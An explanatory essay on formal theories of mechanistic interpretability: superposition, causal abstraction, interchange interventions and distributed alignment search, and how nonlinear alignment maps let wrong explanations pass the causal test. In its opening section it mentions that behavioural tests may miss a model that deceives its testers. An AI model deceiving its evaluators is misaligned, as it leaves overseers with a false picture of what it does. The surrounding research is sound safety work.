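# Formal Theories of Neural Network Interpretability as Work for Logicians and Mathematicians

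## What is interpretability research, and why would it need mathematicians?

Interpretability research studies what a trained AI system has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because engineers choose a system's architecture, data and training procedure, but training then sets millions or billions of numbers inside the system, and nobody writes down the method those numbers carry out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it. They regard the gap as a safety problem because tests of outward behaviour may miss a model that deceives its testers.

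Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Most of this work is experimental, but a smaller part consists of definitions, theorems and proofs. This raises the practical question of whether the field employs a meaningful number of people trained in logic or pure mathematics, or only uses their terminology.

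### How a neural network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the notation x ↦ σ(Wx + b) for a layer, where W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of constants and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each coordinate of a layer is called a neuron, and the list of numbers that a layer produces on a given input is its activation. Today's language models add attention layers, which mix information across the words of a text, and often use smoother relatives of ReLU.

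The nonlinear function is essential because a linear map followed by another is still linear, so without it a hundred layers could compute no more than one. Using ReLU, two neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x); for x = −3 the sum is 0 + 3.

Anyone who has the weights can therefore write down exactly what the network computes, as one enormous formula. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that such a formula explains nothing on its own, because it only restates the behaviour in other symbols. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts, what each one does, how their organisation produces the behaviour, and what would change if someone altered a part.

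Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property (say, whether a noun is plural) off a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with it. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for example by overwriting part of an activation with its value on a different input and checking whether the output changes.

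On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, which mathematicians call addition modulo 12. In one successful case, researchers trained a small network to add modulo a prime number and then worked out how it did so. A person would add the numbers and subtract the modulus if needed, but the network, in effect, turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, which is a version of the Fourier transform. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the case to show that networks may solve familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. By their standard, someone who understands a network's mechanism can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

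### Features and why they overlap

Researchers first look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". The exact definition is disputed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which would include an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network discovers before any chemist does. They tentatively chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition.

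Most features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of a photograph contain a dog's head. Sparsity lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features: A, "the text is in French"; B, "the text mentions a price"; and C, "the text quotes a poem". Each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. An activation of the layer is a point in the plane, where three directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so we place the features' directions 120 degrees apart. A is at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions. To read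 a feature back, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and apply ReLU.

| Features present | Activation | Raw readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, recovery is perfect because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two present, each appears at half strength. With all three, their directions cancel and nothing is left.

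Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features appear together. Suppose each feature appears independently in one text out of a hundred. Two or more then appear together in about 3 texts out of 10,000, and the triangle gives a wrong reading only in those texts. Giving A and B an axis each and ignoring C gives a wrong reading whenever C is present, which is in 100 texts out of 10,000. If each feature instead appears in eight texts out of ten, the triangle fails on about nine texts in ten and the two-axis arrangement on eight, so the triangle no longer has an advantage.

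Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in tiny networks trained on artificial data. They trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

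The two neurons in the triangle are the two coordinates. The first is 1 when A alone is present and −0.5 when B or C alone is. The second is 0 when A alone is present, when no feature is present, and when B and C occur together. Someone who sees only that the second neuron is 0 cannot tell a French text from an English text that quotes both a price and a poem. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues report that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to match a single clean feature.

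A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of dimensions could therefore hold millions of features, which is also why nobody can identify them by inspection. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. It works only in part. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which Gao and colleagues replaced some of the internal activations of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, with reconstructions from a list of 16 million directions. GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

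### What the theory has to settle

Failures of this kind could mean that the tools need more work, or that the assumptions behind them are wrong. Sharkey and colleagues say that the methods for breaking networks into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Three groups of theorists have approached this problem in different ways.

One group asks when an explanation is correct. Two researchers can study the same network, describe different algorithms, and both have supporting experiments. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that there is "no precise notion of a valid interpretation" and instead define when two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. The most developed answer, causal abstraction, requires that interventions on the simple algorithm and on the network match under a fixed translation. The difficulty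 is deciding which translations to allow.

Another group asks how a network can compute so much with so few neurons. The triangle only stores features and reads them back, but a useful network must also combine them, for instance to flag texts that are in French *and* mention a price. A thousand features form 499,500 such pairs, and a layer with one neuron per pair would be absurdly large. Elhage and colleagues showed a small network computing absolute values on features that were in superposition, so some such computation is possible. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a paper on feature geometry, Adler and Shavit proved that computing with features in superposition takes more neurons than only representing them. Working out how many more means finding the smallest number of neurons that any network could use.

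The remaining group concerns the shape of features. The triangle relied on the assumption that each feature is a direction and that its strength is a length along it. A famous example supports this assumption: in the vectors that language software assigns to words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But a feature with many values, such as the day of the year, might lie along a closed curve instead of a line. Sharkey and colleagues note that the claim that *all* concepts are directions has already failed for some models. They add that the arrangement of features relative to one another seems to reflect their meaning, which a bare list of directions leaves out.

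### What would count as employing mathematicians

All of this sounds like work for mathematicians, and Levine says so outright. *Math for AI Safety* is a recruiting document, organised by mathematical field, with open problems for people who have no experience in the area. It shows that there are questions a mathematician could start on now, though not that anyone will pay for the answers. The list of open problems behind it began with one AI model writing some 200 pages of them in a single night and another checking them.

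Other theorists expect less from proof. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict that the theory of neural networks will develop more like a science than like a branch of mathematics, with accurate average-case predictions mattering more than rigorous worst-case bounds. Their paper focuses more on training than on what a trained network computes, so the prediction applies only partly to interpretability. If it is right, though, the field may prefer to hire physicists rather than mathematicians.

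That is why we have to distinguish between the kinds of training. Pure mathematicians study structures such as groups, spaces and numbers, and prove theorems about them. Mathematical logicians study formal languages, proofs, models and the limits of what one can compute or prove. Theoretical computer scientists prove how much time, memory or hardware a task requires, so they are used to asking questions like how few neurons it needs. Statisticians ask what a finite sample can establish, for instance whether the features that a sparse autoencoder finds are really in the network or are artefacts of the method. Physicists bring approximations, limits and phase diagrams, and Elhage and colleagues borrowed phase diagrams to show when superposition occurs.

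The word "logic" has more than one meaning in this literature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it for a disciplined way of arguing from observations to mechanisms, which they develop from a comparison with neuroscience. A set theorist isn't especially qualified for that work. Levine has a section on mathematical logic, but it covers cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code, and Levine puts learned features under algebra.

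Levine also warns, in a footnote, that mathematics has marginalised itself before by treating complexity theory, cryptography and statistics as other people's subjects. This is sensible advice to the profession, but if jobs were counted that broadly, a field full of computer scientists could look like one that hires algebraists. So "mathematically trained" will mean having or studying for a doctorate in pure mathematics or mathematical logic, with theoretical computer science, statistics and physics counted separately.

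Given that definition, "meaningful numbers" depends on three things one can check: the share of the theoretical papers' authors who are mathematically trained, how many such people there are, and whether this research is their main job. The share is the simplest to check, but it can mislead. If a dozen papers make up most of a topic, five or six mathematicians can be a large fraction of its authors. Some of them may also hold ordinary university chairs and write on neural networks in their spare time.

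The second check is therefore the number of paid posts that such people could win because of a mathematics doctorate. Courses and conferences do not count because they are not salaried jobs. This excludes the Iliad Intensive, a month-long programme listed by Levine and aimed at mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists.

The last check is whether the work uses what mathematicians and logicians were taught. A topologist who spends the week writing training code is not using topology. Using linear algebra is not enough either, because the triangle above needs only the first-year kind, which every physicist and engineer also knows. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer case of work that uses a mathematician's training. It treats an explanation as a pair of maps, one for the network's structure and one for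 its behaviour, and requires the two to agree in the sense of category theory, the abstract study of structures and the maps between them. Few engineers learn category theory, and a category theorist could check the definitions on the first day.

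## When does an algorithm correctly explain a network?

Suppose a network takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum, so that (1, 2, 3) gives 6. One proposed explanation is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Correct answers cannot confirm this, because a network that started with y + z would give the same answers. The explanation implies that some part of the network holds S and that later layers use whatever value is there.

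A researcher can test this with a swap. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the values of the part that supposedly holds S, which should represent 9. She then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrites that part with the recorded values, and lets the later layers finish. If the proposal is right, the network adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* and call the swap an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. An output of 12 is informative because neither input produces it alone. The output would stay at 6 if the overwritten part had no influence, and it would be 15 if that part carried everything about the source.

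Causal abstraction turns this test into a general definition of a correct explanation.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The proposed algorithm is a causal model with inputs x, y and z and three rules: S = x + y, w = z, and output = S + w. The network is also a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its rule is the weighted sum and nonlinear function that produce its value. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with a network's weights can measure and manipulate every part of it, which nobody can do for the weather or an economy.

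An intervention changes the rule of one or more variables and leaves the other rules unchanged. A hard intervention replaces a rule with a constant. If we set S to 9 while the input is (1, 2, 3), then x and y are still 1 and 2, but the output becomes 12. A soft intervention replaces a rule with a different rule. If we make S the product of x and y, S becomes 2 and the output becomes 5. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant is the value the variable takes when the same model runs on another input.

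### Two routes to the same place

To compare the algorithm with the network, we need a translation between them, called an alignment map. The term is unrelated to AI alignment. The map assigns a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm, and a value of that variable to each pattern of activity in the group. It may leave some neurons out as irrelevant. In the simplest adding network, a neuron n₁ holds x + y and a neuron n₂ holds z, so we read S off n₁ and w off n₂. In a larger network, S might be spread over fifty neurons, and many slightly different patterns might all stand for S = 9.

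The map also translates interventions, so setting n₁ to 9 in the network becomes setting S to 9 in the algorithm. Some interventions have no translation, and the definition ignores them. For example, if fifty neurons jointly encode S, setting three of them to zero may produce a state that doesn't correspond to any value of S.

Now take an intervention that does have a translation, such as setting n₁ to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3). One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The network ends with n₁ = 9, n₂ = 3 and an output of 12, which translates to S = 9, w = 3 and an output of 12. Or one can translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm, which also ends with S = 9, w = 3 and an output of 12. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two routes agree for every intervention that has a translation. In symbols,

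τ(Solve(N with i)) = Solve(A with ω(i)),

where N is the network, A the algorithm, i the intervention, τ the translation of states, ω the translation of interventions, and Solve gives the values that all the variables of a model end up with.

Without interventions, a network can match the algorithm on all thousand inputs even if the algorithm doesn't correctly explain it. Suppose n₁ holds x alone and n₂ holds y + z. If we overwrite n₁ with its value on (4, 5, 6), this network outputs 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12, so n₁ does not hold S. An algorithm that adds y and z first explains this network correctly.

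The same test can also expose a neuron that a probe wrongly suggests the network uses. If the rival also had a neuron n₃ that held x + y and fed into nothing, a probe would find S there, yet overwriting n₃ would leave the output at 6. Geiger and colleagues used a simple network of this kind in 2021 to prove this formally. They also objected to attribution methods, which score how much each part contributes to an output. Such a score is a single number, so it may show that n₁ matters, but not that n₁ holds x + y or what the network combines it with.

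Once the researcher has chosen which neurons belong to S, she can work out how the network encodes S by running it on each input and translating the pattern in those neurons into the value S has for that input. For example, S is 9 on (4, 5, 6), so whatever value n₁ has on that input translates to 9. In the rival network, n₁ is 4 on both (4, 5, 6) and (4, 0, 6), but S is 9 on the first and 4 on the second, so no consistent translation exists and the proposed abstraction fails.

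### Where the definition came from

Causality researchers developed the condition before anyone applied it to neural networks. They wanted to know when a coarse description of a system is still a causal description. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. A diet can raise the total through either one, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect, and no translation from the detailed model to the coarse one can make the two routes agree.

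Rubenstein and colleagues called a translation that satisfies the condition an exact transformation. Their models are probabilistic, so the two routes have to produce the same probability distribution, not just the same values. They also required every intervention on the coarse model to correspond to at least one on the detailed model. Otherwise one could use the coarse model to reason about changes that nobody could make.

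Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that this definition is too permissive. Two models that really differ can satisfy it because of a convenient choice of probabilities, or because interventions can be translated separately from states. They therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions. In the strictest, constructive abstraction, the detailed model's variables fall into non-overlapping groups, and each group determines one variable of the coarse model.

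One of their examples is an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. This model is a faithful abstraction if the only possible interventions are to run or withhold an advertisement. But forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart in a model that contains only group totals. So a coarse model, including an explanation of a network, may be a faithful abstraction for one set of interventions and not for a larger one.

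Geiger and colleagues chose constructive abstraction for networks because a group of neurons is simply a vector, which is what interpretability researchers already study. It also lets the algorithm be much simpler than the wiring. Every neuron in a layer may have a connection from z, but if the swaps show that z makes no difference to what n₁ contributes, the algorithm can leave that link out. (How constructive abstraction relates to its nearest neighbour, strong abstraction, is still a live question: Beckers and Halpern conjectured that the two coincide under minor technical conditions, while *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) offers examples where they differ.)

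### Scoring a partial match

The condition is all or nothing, and no trained network is likely to meet it perfectly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers and Halpern, with Frederick Eberhardt, relaxed it by measuring the distance between the results of the two routes and taking the largest. Interpretability researchers more often use interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger and colleagues trace to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). It is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

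accuracy = (swaps where the outputs agree) ÷ (all swaps tried).

The table shows five swaps under the hypothesis that n₁ holds S. The algorithm always outputs x + y from the source plus z from the base.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Network where n₁ holds x + y | Rival where n₁ holds x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (5, 0, 4) | (3, 8, 1) | 15 | 15 | 7 |
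| (2, 6, 1) | (8, 6, 5) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (9, 1, 7) | (0, 4, 4) | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **5/5 = 100%** | **2/5 = 40%** |

The rival passes whenever the base and the source have the same y, since moving x over then has the same effect as moving x + y. This happens in one in ten of the million possible pairs of base and source, so the rival's accuracy is 10%. It scores higher in the table because two of the five pairs share a y. A test using only such pairs would give this wrong hypothesis 100%. If the source is always identical to the base, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task, and the rival again gets 100%.

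An accuracy figure therefore means little without the distribution of swaps used to compute it. The definition in Geiger and colleagues explicitly includes a probability distribution over interventions. The result also depends on whether one takes the average or the worst case. The rival is right on 10% of all pairs, but the largest-distance measure gives it an error of 9, which occurs when one y is 0 and the other is 9.

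Testing the whole algorithm also requires swapping w, and swapping S and w together from two different sources. For three digits, there are a billion combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues exhaustively checked a smaller case, a network that sees two pairs of shapes and answers yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations with two sources. They had set the weights by hand so that a simple algorithm (compare the shapes in each pair, then compare the two results) would abstract the network, and the algorithm passed every test. A language model has too many possible inputs for an exhaustive check, so researchers can only test a sample.

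### Testing a language model

The first tests on language models used BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the task of deciding how two sentences relate. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) describes one on sentence pairs that differ in a single word and may contain a negation. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the relation between the two words, for instance that one is more general than the other, and combines it with the negation to reach an answer. The researchers considered 36 places in BERT that might hold this variable, ran some swaps at each, and chose the most promising, the vector for the changed word of the second sentence at the third layer. After more swaps there, they used a search procedure to find four large subsets of the data on which BERT behaved as the algorithm required. Because they had searched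 for such subsets, the result shows that the algorithm describes BERT on those sentences but gives much less evidence about the rest.

Geiger and colleagues tried something harder in 2021. Their sentences combine quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, the pair "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" is labeled a contradiction, because the second sentence means that every angry baker eats some bread. A program produces the labels by working up a tree, relating the matching words first, then the matching phrases, and finally the whole sentences. The researchers therefore had a complete algorithm for the task and could ask whether a network had learned to use it.

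BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that began from random weights, were trained on the hardest version of the data. Its training set is provably the smallest from which a simple symbolic model could learn to solve the test perfectly. Both networks learned the training examples almost perfectly (99.99% for BERT and 99.42% for the BiLSTM). On the test set, BERT scored 88.50% without being given the tree, while the BiLSTM scored 46.32% and a specialised network with the tree built into its design scored 80.21%.

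The experiment tested whether BERT had worked out the tree for itself. For each node, the experiment used a simplified algorithm that computes the relation at that node and uses it in the final answer. One of these algorithms computes the relation between the two object phrases, such as "some stale bread" and "some bread". The experiment then looked for a place in the network that held this relation. Each candidate place was overwritten with its value on another pair of sentences, and the network's new label was compared with the algorithm's. BERT matched part of the tree, but the BiLSTM showed no such structure.

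That result supports the method, which distinguished two networks with nearly identical training scores, but the explanation of BERT is incomplete. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes BERT as only partially representing the relations between phrases, and suggests teaching it the rest by training it on the swaps themselves. The swaps used to test the explanation could then also make it true.

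### When no neuron holds the sum

These experiments looked for a variable in whole vectors or groups of neurons. But as the triangle of features in the previous section showed, a network can spread a feature across neurons that also serve other features. Suppose our adding network stores S and z in a tilted way:

n₁ = 0.6 S − 0.8 z  
n₂ = 0.8 S + 0.6 z

The output is −0.2 n₁ + 1.4 n₂ = S + z, so the network adds correctly. On (1, 2, 3), n₁ and n₂ are −0.6 and 4.2, and on (4, 5, 6) they are 0.6 and 10.8. If we swap n₁ alone, the output is 5.76, and if we swap n₂ alone, it is 15.24. Neither is close to 12. Swapping both gives 15, because it replaces z as well as S.

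Yet S does lie along a direction of the plane. If we turn the axes by 53.1 degrees, one new coordinate is exactly S and the other exactly z. We can then replace the S coordinate with 9, leave the z coordinate at 3 and turn the axes back. The neurons become 3 and 9, and the output is −0.6 + 12.6 = 12.

Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention, and distributed alignment search is the method for finding the right turn. The researcher supplies an algorithm and many pairs of inputs. For each pair the method performs the swap in the turned coordinates and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's own weights as they are. For the base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), different angles give these outputs:

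| Direction swapped, as an angle from n₁ | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (n₁ alone) | 5.76 | 12 |
| 45° | 10.68 | 12 |
| 53.1° | 12.00 | 12 |
| 60° | 13.03 | 12 |
| 90° (n₂ alone) | 15.24 | 12 |

One pair is not enough to determine the angle. For this pair, the wrong angle of 124.7 degrees also gives 12. But when the source is (7, 2, 0), the algorithm and the correct angle still give 12, while 124.7 degrees gives 4.8. The search therefore needs many pairs, and researchers should test the rotation on pairs that the search did not use. A real layer with thousands of dimensions has far more possible rotations, and S may take up several coordinates instead of one.

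Geiger and colleagues also applied the search to a network trained on the task with pairs of shapes. Looking at its weights gave no hint of the simple algorithm, but the search found a rotation after which the algorithm abstracted the network.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues later extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple task about numbers. Their version, Boundless DAS, learns by training some choices that the original method made by brute-force search, according to Zhang's (2024) short survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*. Wu and colleagues found that true-or-false variables from a readable algorithm matched parts of Alpaca's activations, and that the match held when they changed the inputs and the context.

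### Editing a rule instead of replacing it

The older theory's hard and soft interventions discard a variable's whole rule, so they cannot change S and preserve z when the same neurons hold both, as in the tilted network. The main contribution of Geiger and colleagues is to allow any transformation that takes the old rule and returns a new one, which they call an interventional.

Suppose a single neuron stores both numbers as 10 S + z. It contains 33 on (1, 2, 3) and 96 on (4, 5, 6). A hard intervention that sets it to 96 on the first input also overwrites z, so the network outputs 9 + 6 = 15. An interventional can instead take the value the neuron would have contained, keep the last digit, and replace the rest with 9. The neuron then contains 93, and later layers that unpack the two numbers output 12. The turned swap in the tilted network is an interventional of the same sort.

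Allowing any transformation is too permissive on its own, because for any two models with the same variables, some interventional turns one into the other. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out collections of interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two respects. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two changes affect the same variable, the second must override the first. Changes to the packed neuron meet both requirements. We can set the last digit before or after the rest, and if we set S to 9 and then to 4, it is 4. The change "turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0" fails the second requirement, because doing it twice restores the original value instead of having the same effect as doing it once.

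They call such a collection an intervention algebra and prove that any collection generated by soft interventions on single variables is one. An intervention algebra has the same structure as hard interventions on some other set of variables, even if none of those variables corresponds to an individual neuron. For the packed neuron, those variables are S and z.

This gives a definition of a feature, which the field lacked. A modular feature is one of a set of variables obtained by a reversible translation of the network, where interventions on the set form an algebra of this kind. It must be possible to change the features separately, but they need not be properties that people understand, or even directions. The requirement of separate change is a problem for features in superposition. The triangle's three features, for example, interfere with one another, and no rotation of a plane provides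 three independent coordinates.

### One language for many methods

With interventionals available, Geiger and colleagues can describe most of the common interpretability methods as tests of some algorithm under some translation.

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, is usually an interchange intervention under a different name. Ablation, which deletes or scrambles a component to see what breaks, needs an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the component is intact. If we scramble n₁ and the adding network fails, we learn that n₁ matters, but we can't establish that it holds x + y, because the algorithm has no variable for that sum.

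Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, swaps in values that should leave the output unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention swaps in a value that should change it predictably. For the input (1, 2, 3), a researcher could replace the part supposed to hold S with its value on (0, 3, 8), where S is also 3, and the part supposed to hold w with its value on (5, 5, 3), where z is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays at 6. In the rival network, where n₁ holds x and n₂ holds y + z, it becomes 0 + 8 = 8. The method makes such replacements along every connection and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Geiger and colleagues classify it with ablation because it never intervenes on the algorithm, using it only to decide which inputs are interchangeable.

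In this theory, a sparse autoencoder is a translation from an activation to a list of feature strengths and back. If the reconstruction were perfect, the translation would be reversible, and one could swap a feature in the list and translate the result back. Because the reconstruction is never perfect, Geiger and colleagues treat a sparse autoencoder as an approximate transformation of the network. Distributed alignment search starts from an algorithm and looks for its variables, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without reference to any algorithm, so a researcher still has to find out which of its features, if any, correspond to S.

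Activation steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour, also fits, but the added vector may push the activation to a value that no input would produce. The researcher may then have found a way to control the network without learning how it normally works.

With a common language, researchers can see such differences and score different methods on the same swaps. It is less clear whether the theory amounts to a foundation. Zhang considers it incomplete because it mostly formalises methods that already existed and is more about when two models are equivalent than about abstraction proper. The criticism has some force, since the theory provides a standard for judging a proposed algorithm but doesn't supply the algorithm. In the sentence experiments the algorithm came from linguistics and logic, but no such algorithm is available for most of what a language model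 does.

The theory also leaves open which translations to allow. If features are always directions, rotations are enough. Geiger and colleagues do not assume this, so their definitions permit any reversible translation, including highly nonlinear ones that another neural network has to learn. They treat the choice of translation as a hypothesis to test by experiment. But a more flexible translation also makes it easier for a wrong algorithm to pass as a correct explanation.

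## Can the causal test be passed by a wrong explanation?

A wrong explanation can pass the causal test, and how easily it passes depends on which alignment maps we allow. If the map may be any reversible function, almost any algorithm passes the test on almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved this (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) and also trained maps that matched an algorithm to language models whose weights were random. Limiting the map to linear functions helps, but some dubious explanations still pass.

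### A map that contains the answers

Suppose a network receives two bits, p and q, and answers yes if they differ, a function logicians call exclusive or (XOR). Its first layer only copies the bits, so n₁ = p and n₂ = q, and the later layers answer yes if |n₁ − n₂| is above 0.5. Someone proposes that the first layer holds a variable V, "at least one bit is 1", and that the network then answers yes if V is true and the bits are not both 1. This algorithm gives the right answers, but the first layer has not computed V.

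We can make the algorithm pass anyway. We give each input a code of two numbers, either of which identifies the input by itself: (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), (1, 0) becomes (3, 3), and (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). We declare that the first number holds V. For the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 0), replacing the first number of the base's code with the source's gives (3, 1). No input produces this code, so we may choose which activation it stands for. We choose one that no input produces and at which the later layers happen to give the algorithm's answer.

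| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activation we assign to the code | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | yes | (5, 0) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | no | (6, 6) | no |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | no | (7, 7) | no |

Infinitely many unused activations produce each answer, so we can map each of the 12 mixed codes to one that produces the algorithm's answer. The algorithm then has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, because we chose the map to give those answers.

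The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. A language model has infinitely many possible inputs, but they can be listed in order, and so can the codes that swaps produce. The activations that lead to a given answer are too numerous to list, because a small enough change to an activation leaves the answer the same. So there is always an unused activation for the next code. At least one number in each layer's code is never swapped, and it carries forward whatever the algorithm's later variables need.

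The theorem has five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs, as is the case for texts and digital images.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

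The adding network from the previous section, with n₁ = x + y and n₂ = z, shows why it matters that layers give different inputs different activations. Its activation is (3, 3) on both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). Suppose we try to match the network to an algorithm that first computes y + z and then adds x. If we swap in y + z = 11 from (4, 5, 6), the algorithm outputs 12 for the first base and 13 for the second. The network has the same activation for both bases, so it cannot produce both outputs, and no map works, however complicated.

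Real networks rarely discard information so neatly. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with random weights gives every input a different activation with probability 1. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activation.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

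The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps with distributed alignment search, replacing the usual rotation with a reversible neural network. They started with a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved a version of the previous section's two-pairs task almost perfectly.

With rotations, the accuracy of the sensible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the earlier layers hold the variables in a more accessible form. With the nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

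The other test used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The nonlinear maps still matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random.

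The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. A random network still passes on the names and their order in scrambled form, and a powerful map can learn to unscramble them, work out the answer, and insert an activation that produces it. Because the map is solving the task itself, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

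The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store a table of answers. The Pythia results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

But researchers need a reason for the restriction. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features correspond to directions, and the evidence for it is mixed. The restriction also risks circularity, because a researcher who wants to learn how a network stores a variable has to assume part of the answer before testing. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of the Pythia results, but admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Their linear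 maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

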